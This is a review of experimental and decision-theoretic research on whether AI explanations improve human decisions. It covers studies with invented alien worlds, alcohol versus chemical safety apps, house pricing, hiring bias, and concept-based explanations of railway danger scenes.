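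Even when the researcher knows the exact value of the content, a score of 82 can arise in different ways. Participants may have reversed the AI's answer in only 10 of the 25 marked cases, or they may have reversed it in all 25 and also, by mistake, in three or four of the others.

People can gain more from an explanation than a perfect decision maker would, because they may start from a lower score. For example, participants who distrust good advice may get only 76 right without the marks. If the marks raise their score to 82, they gain 6 points, while a perfect decision maker would gain 5. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore distinguish the theoretical value of an explanation from its *behavioral value*, which is its effect on real people's performance and can be negative.

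### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

In the 100-case example, the decision maker sees only the AI's answer and the mark. A loan officer also sees the application, which changes how much an explanation could help. The first version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proves that an explanation computed only from the input and a fixed model cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who sees the input and knows how inputs relate to outcomes.

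The proof relies on a given application always producing the same output and explanation. Suppose the reasoner knows that applicants with exactly these details repay 70% of the time. The explanation is identical for all of them, so the probability stays at 70% and the best action stays the same. Such an explanation is a *garbling* of the input, meaning it can lose information but can't add any. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves the same principle for any way of scoring decisions. The AI's advice is also a garbling of the input, so this reasoner doesn't need the AI either.

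Real people, however, can gain from such an explanation because it makes information easier to process. An officer with five minutes and dozens of entries to read may weigh them badly, or choose carelessly even after weighing them well. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, points out that processing data can make a calculation feasible even though it adds no information.

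People can also learn from an explanation some of what the model learned from many past loans about how inputs relate to outcomes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives a mathematical example of someone interpreting a count without knowing the average count. Subtracting the average first helps this person because it uses a number they didn't know, even though it is a fixed calculation on data they already have.

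This kind of learning has limits. Hullman, Guo and Ustun argue that people who need some evidence of their own before they change a decision can't benefit if they know nothing about how the inputs or the AI's answers relate to outcomes, unless the explanation directly states how likely the AI is to be right. Models of human reasoning would have to address which of these processes people actually go through. The proof also doesn't apply if the AI uses data that the officer can't see, such as account records, because the explanation can then convey new facts.

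All explanations computed from the same input and model therefore have the same ceiling. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, describes this ceiling as a property of the task rather than of the explanation method. It depends on how much an ideal reasoner gains from seeing the input. If that gain is small, the task is a poor test of any explanation. But researchers can't use a shared ceiling to tell which explanation is better. To do that, they have to leave out the input, as in the 100-case example, or run an experiment.

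What people already know also reduces the room for improvement. Hullman, Guo and Ustun estimate that knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material would cut an ideal reasoner's average error in predicting its price by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already knows people's own price estimates, the same three facts cut the error by only 9 points, because those estimates reflect much of the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise treats assistance as depending on the joint value of what the AI and the person know, rather than on the AI's value alone.

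In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed an explanation around the information people miss. They had 421 online participants estimate the prices of 12 houses, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. Two of the six facts about each house were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had altered scales, so participants could hardly use them, but one of the AIs had learned to use both.

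With this AI, advice alone cut participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points, and advice with SHAP scores cut it by 5.88. When the researchers also highlighted the features through which the AI added most to people's own judgments, the error fell by 6.94 points. With a second AI, which didn't use the two disguised features, advice with highlighting cut the error by only 5.31 points, which suggests that drawing attention to some features was not the only reason highlighting helped. The experiment shows that such an explanation can work, but it doesn't show how often real users lack knowledge that an explanation could provide, because the researchers built that gap into the task.

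### What participants need to know

The perfect decision maker in the 100-case example knows the payoffs and knows that the AI is usually wrong in marked cases. Researchers can't fairly hold participants to that standard without giving them this information. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) say that participants in any experiment that claims to show that people decide badly must know the possible states and actions, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about the frequencies to work out the best action. A set of solved practice cases can convey the frequencies approximately.

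They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The requirement applied to the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Researchers often told participants the AI's overall accuracy and then showed them cases in which its accuracy was different, as Cau and Spano did in their loan experiment. Many researchers also paid participants by one scoring rule and judged them by another, so a participant could decide sensibly under the first and look irrational under the second.

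Hullman, Kale and Hartline illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book 20 flights. An AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and each wrong decision costs the participant 50 cents. Participants who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But the participants don't know how often flights are delayed, or exactly what the AI's confidence percentage means, so they can't work out when to follow the AI. The study can show that the explanation changed their behavior, but not that their decisions were unreasonable.

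The same issue affects measures of reliance. In the 100-case example, the best possible decision maker still accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones. The usual definition of appropriate reliance counts all 15 as failures, although nobody with the same information could do better. The marks even raise this person's under-reliance from 0 cases to 10. Researchers should therefore compare participants' scores with 85 rather than 100.

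Participants can fall short of 85 for several reasons. They may start with wrong beliefs about the AI's accuracy, or fail to notice or understand the mark. They may understand it without concluding that the AI is probably wrong, or reach that conclusion and follow the AI anyway. Hullman, Kale and Hartline call these, in order, prior, receiver, updating and optimization loss. Misunderstanding the task can look like any of them. Asking participants how likely the AI is to be right before they decide can help narrow down the cause. Those who answer 40% and still follow the AI have understood the mark but haven't acted on it.

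Researchers studying how well people use an explanation have good reason to give participants a list of frequencies, even though loan officers don't receive one and leaving it out may seem more realistic. Jessica Hullman (2024) argues in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* that participants without this information will fill the gaps in different ways, with goals and beliefs that may not resemble those of people doing the real job. The information isn't needed in a study that only describes how officers normally decide.

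### Exact values and estimates

In an abstract task, the researcher chooses how often the AI is right, which cases carry a mark and what a correct answer earns, so the value of 5 points is exact. The calculation also helps in planning a study. If each participant judges 20 cases in the same proportions, one who uses the marks perfectly will get one more answer right. A small study could easily miss that gain if participants use the marks only partly.

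A bank would have to estimate the frequencies from past loans. Few applications are identical, and if the researcher treats each as unique, each will seem to predict its outcome perfectly. The ideal reasoner would then score 100%, which makes the ceiling useless. To avoid this, Hullman, Guo and Ustun group similar cases and accept only groupings that work about as well on cases they have set aside as on the rest. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcomes. Either way, the result depends on the researcher's choices. If the groups are too coarse, for example, participants who see the full applications may beat the estimated ceiling.

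Some outcomes are also missing. The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In a medical example by Hullman, Guo and Ustun, the doctor learns whether a patient had the disease only if the patient has a biopsy. Sometimes a substitute is available. In an analysis of chest X-rays, Guo, Wu and colleagues used blood test results as the true state.

Estimates can still reveal a large amount of unused information. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to recognize deepfakes (videos faked with AI). The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, while the decisions people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%.

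### Unclear payoffs and other purposes

The value of an explanation depends on the payoffs, which are often unclear. Suppose the 100 cases are all applications that the AI has flagged, so its 20 errors are good customers whom the bank would turn away. Reversing the AI's answer in the marked cases keeps 15 good customers but produces 10 bad loans. If a bad loan costs as much as a lost customer, the gain is worth 5 lost customers. If it costs 1.5 times as much, the gain is zero, and above that the officer should ignore the marks. A bad loan may well cost a bank far more than a lost customer.

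For such situations, Hullman, Guo and Ustun propose calculating the value over a range of payoffs and taking the lowest. In the loan example the lowest value is zero, which means only that the marks won't help every bank. The method is more useful for comparing two signals, because one that does at least as well over the whole range is at least as good for every decision about the same state. It still works only if past cases are a guide to future ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be true for decisions such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up.

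Explanations also have purposes other than improving the decisions of the person the AI advises. Hullman, Guo and Ustun give the example of an online lender that must by law tell refused applicants the main reasons. Their framework can partly cover this case by treating the applicant as the decision maker, who chooses what to change to get a different result. But an applicant may also want the reasons in order to contest the refusal, or because the lender owes them an account of it. The framework assigns zero value to an explanation that can't improve any decision, even if the applicant has a right to it.

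Readers raised related objections in the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* One pointed out that a radiologist who is liable for mistakes may have good reason to avoid an AI that doesn't explain its outputs, however accurate it is. Another imagined an AI that rejects a loan applicant because being trans makes the applicant's job less secure. The loan officer learns this and then grants the loan. If the payoff counts only repayment, the explanation may have made the officer's decision worse.

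Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher specified the wrong decision problem, but replied that vague XAI studies rarely explore them. The bank could add a penalty for unfair refusals to the payoffs, and the explanation would then have value because it helps the officer recognize such refusals. But the bank would have to know in advance which reasons its officers and applicants will find unfair, and it may learn that only by showing them the explanations.

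## Experiments set in invented worlds

Some experiments are set in an invented world that participants know nothing about. Because the researchers write its rules, they know what participants already know and how much an explanation could add. A bank can only estimate these things for its loan officers. Two series of experiments used worlds with aliens. In the first, participants used an AI's rules about what aliens like to eat and which medicines they need. In the second, they ran a zoo and had to work out what to feed its aliens.

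### Rules about aliens' food and medicine

Rules can be complicated because there are many of them, each one is long, they define new terms, or they repeat the same condition. Someone designing an algorithm to produce simple rules has to decide which of these to reduce first. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much each kind of complexity slows people down. Largely the same team, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), repeated the work with more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

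Participants read that an AI had studied a group of aliens and learned what each one wanted to eat in different situations. There was no AI, and the researchers wrote the rules it had supposedly learned by hand. They imitated the output of rule-learning algorithms so that they could control each property of the rules. They chose aliens because people judge recommendations about familiar situations partly by what they already know. For example, someone who sees soup recommended for a cold evening may approve of it without reading the rules.

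Each question was about a different alien, to discourage participants from carrying over what they had learned about the previous one. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains, dairy and so on, so that everyone used the same categories. A second version replaced the food with medicine and the situations with symptoms, but kept the logic of the questions. Each invented drug name began with the same letter as its drug type (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics), to make the names about as easy to follow as those of foods.

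A simplified question might look like this. An alien counts as "restless" if it is humming or pacing, and the AI uses three rules:

- If the alien is restless and it is raining, recommend fruit or dairy.
- If the alien is restless and it is snowing, recommend grains.
- If the alien is sleepy and it is raining, recommend vegetables and spices.

This alien is humming, and it is raining. Lage and colleagues set three tasks about cases like this:

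| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What should the AI recommend? | Any fruit or dairy product |
| Verification | The recommendation is yogurt. Does it fit the rules? | Yes. Humming makes the alien restless, so the first rule applies, and yogurt is dairy |
| Counterfactual question | Suppose it were snowing instead. Would that change whether yogurt fits? | Yes. The second rule would apply, and yogurt is not a grain |

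A counterfactual question differs from a counterfactual explanation because participants have to work out the effect of the change themselves. Narayanan and colleagues used only the verification task. In all three tasks, the rules and the dictionary contain everything needed for a correct answer, so missing information can't cause slow or wrong answers.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments, each once with food and once with medicine. One varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5). Another varied the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether they had names. For example, the rules could either define "restless" as "humming or pacing" or repeat "humming or pacing" each time. The last varied how often each condition appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). The earlier study had a similar design.

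Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of 452. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and analyzed 367. Both teams excluded people mainly for failing the practice questions. This removed many who were rushing for the payment, but probably also some who were trying and couldn't follow the rules, so the results come from people who were already fairly good at the task.

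The table gives the estimated number of seconds that each change added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Food, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Food, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Leaving the new concepts unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
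| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people down most, that length matters less, and that repetition matters little. They point out that machine learning researchers have worked on reducing repetition, which may not be the best use of their effort.

The evidence that new concepts slow people down more than length does comes mostly from the second study, where going from 2 rules to 10 added about 9 seconds and going from 1 new concept to 5 added about 24 seconds. In the first study, the same increase in rules added 26 to 30 seconds and the same increase in concepts added 18 to 34, so neither clearly slowed participants more. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra rules. Part of the time a new concept added was therefore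 due to an extra step of reasoning.

Participants were 8 to 15 seconds faster when concepts had no names. This surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time because "restless" is shorter than "humming or pacing." Both forms convey the same information, so the difference comes from format rather than content. Participants may have been slower with names because they had to look up the definition first, whereas without names they could find the answer in a single long rule.

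This result may not apply to the concepts in real explanations. A loan officer who reads "unstable income" doesn't have to look it up. Lage and colleagues don't determine whether familiarity with a concept matters, and their design couldn't test this because they deliberately used concepts that nobody had used before.

Accuracy changed less than speed. The researchers had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly made people slower. In the second study, no change to the rules had a reliable effect on accuracy. In the medicine version of the first study, participants made more mistakes when the sets of rules were longer, but fewer when there were more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people think more carefully.

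The type of question mattered more. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were 31% to 82% lower, although one of the six differences in accuracy wasn't reliable. Accuracy was lower even though someone guessing has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no counterfactual question and usually a smaller chance on a simulation question, which involves choosing foods from a list. Participants may have had to work out the AI's original recommendation first and then do the same for the changed case.

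### Did food and medicine give the same results?

The food version was meant to feel like a low-risk decision and the medicine version like a high-risk one. In the second study, 21 effects on speed, accuracy or ratings were statistically significant in at least one version. For 19 of these, the estimates for both versions were clearly in the same direction. For the other two, the estimate for one version was inconclusive.

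The effect sizes were less consistent. The number of rules and the number of terms significantly affected speed in only one version. Lage and colleagues write that this was the food version, but the p-values in their table match the medicine version.

The agreement between the two versions shows that the results don't depend on one set of words. The researchers also take it as a sign that general principles for designing explanations may exist. But the two versions shared the same logic, screen layout and kind of participants, and the alien patients were imaginary, so choosing the wrong antibiotic harmed no one. A real restaurant and a real hospital differ in all of these ways, so the agreement is weak evidence that the same rules would suit both.

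Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. They distinguish *intrinsic* tasks, which people can do with the explanation alone, from *extrinsic* tasks, which also require facts about the world. Participants could check whether yogurt fit the rules, which is an intrinsic task, but had no way to check whether yogurt was good for the alien, which is an extrinsic one. A loan officer deciding whether to accept a flag also faces an extrinsic task. The alien experiments can therefore show which rules officers would probably find slow to read, but not which rules would help them catch a mistake.

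### The Alien Zoo

Participants in the food and medicine experiments could see the explanation while they answered. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people can learn from explanations and make better choices afterwards. Players look after a group of aliens called shubs and try to make the group grow. They can feed the shubs five plants, which differ only in leaf color, but don't know which plants are nutritious.

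A player starts with 20 shubs. In each round, the player chooses zero to six leaves of each plant and feeds them to the shubs. A model predicts how well the shubs will do on this meal, and the number of shubs then rises or falls by up to 10, but never below two. After every second round, the player sees a summary of the last two meals and their effects. Players in one condition also see a counterfactual for each meal, which is a different choice of leaves that would have had a better result. Everyone has to stay on this screen for at least 10 seconds. The game lasts 12 rounds, and the five best players in each experiment earn an extra dollar.

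In the first experiment, the shubs grew faster with more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference. Suppose a player chooses three leaves of plant 2, five of plant 4 and four of plant 5. The group shrinks because there is too much of plant 4. The counterfactual might be the same meal with only two leaves of plant 4. The player can't infer the general rule from this one example, but can try fewer leaves of plant 4 next time.

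Kuhl and colleagues trained a model on artificial data and had software compute the counterfactuals, whereas the researchers in the food and medicine experiments wrote their explanations by hand. Using software gave Kuhl and colleagues less control over the explanations, but they argue that a test should include the unhelpful explanations that real algorithms sometimes produce.

The analysis covered 39 of the 45 people recruited. By the last round, none of the 19 players without counterfactuals had more than the minimum of two shubs. Players with counterfactuals improved over time and were reliably ahead from round 9. The task was very hard without help, since only 6 of the 49 possible combinations of plants 4 and 5 satisfied both conditions.

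Kuhl and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without the condition on plant 5 and analyzed data from 43 of the 45 players. This time some players without counterfactuals improved too, but those with counterfactuals were reliably ahead from round 5.

After the game, players said which plants had mattered. In the harder game, players with counterfactuals classified 3.0 of the five plants correctly, compared with 1.9 for the others. In the easier game, the scores were 3.2 and 3.0, which is not a reliable difference, although the two groups differed greatly in their number of shubs. The scoring may have been too crude to show what players had learned. In the easier game, all the players with counterfactuals correctly named plant 2 as important, compared with 57% of the others.

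Players may also have done well without understanding much. A counterfactual in this game is a better move, so a player can copy it in the next round without knowing why it works. The players without counterfactuals were not shown a better move. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a better move they are given, but not that the counterfactual form helps them. The researchers could test that by showing a third group successful meals unrelated to their own choices.

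The results also differ from those of an earlier abstract experiment, in which Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) had participants learn how a system turned inputs labeled A, B and C into an output labeled a or b. Explanations of what would happen if an input changed didn't help them. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their own players learned more because they had a clear goal and could try out each explanation soon after seeing it. Participants in the earlier study saw all the explanations before taking a test. If Kuhl and colleagues are right, the same type of explanation can help people in one task and not in another, even when neither task draws on prior knowledge.

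### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Usually, many different changes would reverse an AI's decision. An algorithm can look for the smallest one, which gives the *closest* counterfactual. But the smallest change may produce a case that never occurs, such as an applicant with a tiny income and enormous savings. Some algorithms therefore consider only *plausible* counterfactuals, for example by choosing from the cases the model was trained on.

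*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used the zoo to compare the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones. Both groups of players saw better meals, so the study avoids the main weakness of comparing counterfactuals with no explanation. The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to work better because they would show players examples representative of the model's training data.

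Among the 74 players Kuhl and colleagues analyzed, those who saw the closest counterfactuals instead ended up with more shubs. The difference was reliable only in the last two rounds, and they say a larger study should confirm it. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how well they could name the important plants or in how helpful they found the feedback.

One explanation the researchers give is that people find an alternative plausible when it is similar to what actually happened. A player who knows nothing about alien diets can't tell whether a meal is typical, but can see that it is close to the last one. Larger changes may also be harder to take in. If the better meal differs in only one plant, the player also learns that this plant mattered, whereas with four differences any of them could be responsible.

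Caution is warranted because the final groups may have differed in more than the explanations they saw. The researchers began with 50 players in each group but excluded 16 from the plausible group and 10 from the closest group. One reason for exclusion was repeating the same meal without improving, which the explanations themselves may have made more or less likely.

The other reason is that a meal in this world counted as plausible if it happened to be in the model's training data. The researchers created every possible meal equally often and trained the model on a sample of them, so the meals left out were no stranger than those included. Loan data, by contrast, contain few people with tiny incomes and enormous savings because such people are rare. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that players could make any change they liked and that changing one plant never affected another. A bank customer,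 however, can't become younger, and a change in income also affects savings.

The experiment is good evidence against the general claim that restricting counterfactuals to the training data makes them easier to learn from. But it provides little evidence about whether a bank should give its applicants plausible counterfactuals, because the reasons for doing so don't apply in the zoo.

### What prior knowledge changes

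Participants have no prior knowledge of the zoo, but measuring the effect of such knowledge requires some people who have it. Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one in four experiments published in 2023. In the familiar version, an app judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using details such as their weight, how much they had drunk and whether they had eaten. In the unfamiliar version, an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The researchers used the same cases in both versions and changed only the names of the inputs and outputs, so units of alcohol, for example, became a chemical's pH.

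Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. Half read counterfactual explanations, for example that the person would have been over the limit on an empty stomach. The others read causal explanations, for example that the person was under the limit because of a full stomach. Participants then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations. In two of the experiments, they predicted what the app would decide. In the other two, they imagined the details were their own and decided whether they would be willing to drive or to handle the chemical.

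The app was always right in two experiments and always wrong in the other two. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's answer. Guessing would match it 50% of the time.

| Participants | App | Task | Familiar (alcohol) | Unfamiliar (chemicals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Right | Predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% |
| 173 | Right | Make one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
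| 184 | Wrong | Predict the app's decision | 42% | 52% |
| 186 | Wrong | Make one's own decision | 43% | 53% |

When the app was right, people matched its answers more often in the familiar version. They already knew that drinking more makes someone more likely to be over the limit, so they had less to learn from the explanations. When the app was wrong, the same knowledge made them less likely to match its answers. They also rated its explanations as much less helpful than participants in the chemical version did, although the logic was the same. People who know nothing about the chemicals have no reason to object to a wrong explanation.

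In the third experiment, participants studied 16 cases, all of which the app got wrong, and then predicted its decisions. In the alcohol version, their predictions still followed their own knowledge more than the app's behavior. A forward simulation test in a familiar domain therefore partly measures what people already believe. An invented world largely removes this problem, but it also removes the knowledge that lets people recognize a bad decision.

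The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations did not depend reliably on the domain in any of the four experiments. In the first experiment, participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but their predictions were equally accurate with either type. In the second, participants given counterfactuals made more accurate decisions of their own than those given causal explanations. When the app was wrong, the type of explanation made no reliable difference.

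This experiment is weak evidence that an unfamiliar domain is good enough for finding out which type of explanation works better. People in the chemical version were barely better than chance even when the app was right, which left little room for one type to do better than the other. Each combination of domain and explanation also had only 40 to 49 participants, which is few for detecting a moderate difference between domains.

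The advantage of counterfactuals in the second experiment may also come from their content rather than their form. They led to more accurate decisions in 8 of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did so in 6. Counterfactuals helped more when it was safe to drive or to handle the chemical, and causal explanations helped more when it wasn't. In both situations, the more helpful explanation mentioned the bad outcome. "Over the limit if she had drunk more" and "over the limit because she drank a lot" both describe how someone ends up over the limit, which may be what people remembered.

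People also bring their values to familiar topics. Before analyzing the second experiment, the researchers excluded 49 people who held strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. These people might have refused to drive in every case, regardless of the explanation. Nobody has comparable convictions about feeding shubs. This makes the zoo task easier to analyze but less like decisions that involve such convictions.

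### Later work on house prices and hiring

More recent experiments have tested counterfactuals in recognizable settings while keeping some of the control of an artificial task. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw scores for each feature's importance, an ordinary counterfactual with specific values, or an *interval counterfactual*, which gives a range of values for each feature.

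Only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly better price estimates than the group without explanations. The group with ordinary counterfactuals also made better estimates, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues describe interval counterfactuals as clearly superior to the other explanations, but this goes beyond their data, because they found no significant differences between the three types. One type can differ significantly from the control group while another doesn't, even if the two types barely differ from each other.

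In the next part of the experiment, participants saw new houses without the AI's prediction or an explanation. They had to estimate the true price and guess the AI's prediction. None of the explanations they had seen earlier helped them do either. Players with counterfactuals kept improving in the zoo, but a counterfactual there contains a better answer that the player can use in the next round. A counterfactual about a house describes another house for which the AI would predict a different price. It doesn't contain the true price of the first house. Participants may also have needed counterfactuals less because they already knew about houses.

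Finally, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, but only when they had all the information about the house. When three of the ten features were hidden, most people in every group relied on the AI. Röber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of trust. The choice doesn't measure whether reliance was appropriate, although in this experiment the AI generally made smaller errors than people who relied on themselves.

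Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, studied whether people adopt an AI's gender bias, and whether counterfactual explanations make this more or less likely. This effect would be hard to produce in an alien world. Participants played a hiring manager and chose between two candidates 60 times. Each candidate had an AI-generated photo and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants made the first 20 decisions alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations and the last 20 alone again.

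The AI was a simple program that always recommended the woman, or always the man, when a pair included one of each. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, for example that the AI would have chosen the other candidate if that candidate had scored higher for education. These explanations were false whenever the candidates differed in gender, because no change in education would have altered the recommendation. The experiment therefore tested explanations that hid the real reason for a decision, not counterfactual explanations in general.

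Only 8 of the 294 participants in the main analysis mentioned noticing any systematic bias. On average, each group followed between 63% and 75% of the AI's recommendations. Explanations made no reliable difference to how often people followed the recommendations or how much they said they trusted the AI.

The groups did differ in the last 20 decisions. Participants who had seen only recommendations moved toward the gender the AI had favored, while those who had also seen explanations moved toward the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people resist the AI's preference, perhaps without realizing it. They didn't test this, and deliberate resistance is unlikely because so few people reported the bias.

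This result comes from only 130 participants. To separate gender bias from differences in qualifications, Kuhl and Bush counted only pairs with equal total scores, and many participants hadn't seen such pairs both before and after working with the AI. The statistical evidence for the reversal is fairly strong (p = 0.003), but the researchers had planned for about 350 participants so that they could detect small effects. They intend to test whether the reversal also occurs with more obvious and more subtle biases.

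If it does, an experiment in the zoo could help explain part of it. Researchers could give players false counterfactuals that hide a simple preference for one plant, and see whether players later avoid that plant. If they do, that would suggest that false explanations can turn people against an AI's choices even on a subject they have no attitudes about. If the reversal occurred only in hiring, people's views about gender would be a more likely cause, though the two tasks would still differ in other ways.

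## Experiments that vary one piece of information at a time

A researcher can use a familiar task and still control what the explanation contains. For example, participants might judge whether someone near railway tracks is in danger, with help from a simulated AI that gives prepared answers. Unlike in the alien zoo, they can draw on their own ideas about danger. The researcher also knows exactly how the explanations differ, whereas explanations from real software usually differ in several ways at once.

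### Railway scenes with hand-picked explanations

An AI that judges danger on a railway has to recognize more than whether a person is present, because a person walking toward the tracks may be in danger, while one walking away probably isn't. To interpret a concept-based explanation of the AI's decision, the user has to work out what the images in it have in common.

Some variation among these images is a good sign. Suppose the AI calls a scene dangerous because someone is walking on the tracks. If the other images show people walking, standing and sitting on tracks, the AI has apparently learned that being on the tracks is what matters. If they instead show people walking in many different places, it has apparently learned to recognize walking.

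Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell these two kinds of variation apart. Thirty-three participants looked at 60 railway scenes, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and five snippets from other railway images. They rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job, although no AI was involved. Müller chose the snippets by hand to match each scene in one of five ways. The examples in the table are for a scene with a person walking on the tracks, and the ratings are averages over all scenes.

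| Type of explanation | What the five snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalization | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller expected generalizations to score as well as precise explanations and better than explanations that named the wrong action. Neither prediction was right. Participants gave about the same rating to an AI that seemed to have overlooked the action as to one that seemed to have misidentified it. They objected much more when the explanation varied the relation to the tracks.

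Participants also described each set of snippets in a few words and gave reasons for their ratings. About 77% of the descriptions mentioned people's relation to the tracks, but only 39% mentioned an action, so some participants may not have noticed that the actions varied. Those who commented on how much the snippets differed from each other almost always complained about it. They may have assumed that an AI that selects similar images should select the most similar ones it can find. The precise explanations may also have been general enough already, since the people in them differed in clothing and identity.

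The ratings are a fairly rough measure of what people thought of the explanations, because they also differed with whether participants agreed with the AI's verdict. When the verdict was "dangerous" and the explanation was precise, the average rating was 90.8 among participants who agreed with the verdict and 40.7 among those who disagreed. Müller had told participants they could weigh the verdict and the explanation however they liked.

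Some of the generalizations showed different actions, but others showed different reasons why a person couldn't see the train, such as facing away or standing behind an obstacle. The generalizations' lower ratings therefore can't be attributed to actions alone.

Müller and Klausing avoided this problem in their 2026 study with a *factorial design*, in which every setting of one feature occurs with every setting of the others. Each of their four features (distance, direction, action and background) matched the original scene in either all five concept images or only two or three. The 59 participants saw the resulting 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) over 128 trials.

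To find the effect of distance, the researchers compare the average rating when distance stays the same with the average when it varies. Both averages cover the same mixture of directions, actions and backgrounds, so none of these can account for the difference. The design can also show whether the effect of one feature depends on another.

It would have been hard to get these images from a real AI, because the images it selects depend on what it has learned. Some of the 16 combinations might never occur, and nobody could be sure which features the AI had used. Müller also notes that in 2025 there were no concept-based methods for abstract categories such as danger. Brunswik's objection to this kind of control still applies, because a real system's mistakes may not resemble the neat ones in the experiment.

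| Feature | Same in all images | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants reliably preferred the AI to keep distance, direction and action the same. The small difference for background could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### Why indifference to the background matters

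If all the dangerous scenes in an AI's training data come from one stretch of railway line, the AI can get the right answers by recognizing the place, without learning anything about people and tracks. It will then pass a test on images from the same stretch but may fail everywhere else. A concept-based explanation should expose this, because the same background will keep appearing. But the explanation helps only if users see the repetition as a fault, and in this experiment, users who did would have given recurring backgrounds lower ratings.

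Only 5 of the 59 participants responded this way, rating the AI at least 5 points higher when the background varied. Another 14 preferred recurring backgrounds by at least that much, and the remaining 40 had no preference that large, so the average isn't the result of two large groups with opposite views cancelling each other out. A lack of warning isn't the reason either, because the instruction video had used the example of recognizing a dog to explain that overly similar concept images raise doubts about whether the AI will cope with other images.

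Müller and Klausing distinguish two faults that a recurring background can reveal: *overfitting*, where the AI uses an irrelevant feature in addition to the relevant ones, and *shortcut learning*, where it uses the irrelevant feature instead. When all three relevant features stayed the same, participants didn't care about the background, which suggests they are indifferent to overfitting. When distance varied, they sometimes preferred the background to recur, and the researchers conclude that people even encourage shortcut learning.

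The evidence for this last conclusion is weak. In both combinations that showed a reliable preference for recurring backgrounds, the action also stayed the same. When only the background recurred and all three relevant features varied, the clearest example of a shortcut, the preference was not reliable.

It is also unclear whether participants failed to detect the flaw or just didn't count it against the AI. Müller and Klausing suspect that people rated the relevance of the features. As support, they cite an earlier experiment in which participants knew that an AI could only detect people, not judge danger, but still marked it down more for missing people who were in danger. Someone could notice the recurring background, infer that the AI used it and still give a good rating because the verdict was right. Asking participants which features the AI relied on, or whether it would work at another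 location, would help separate these possibilities.

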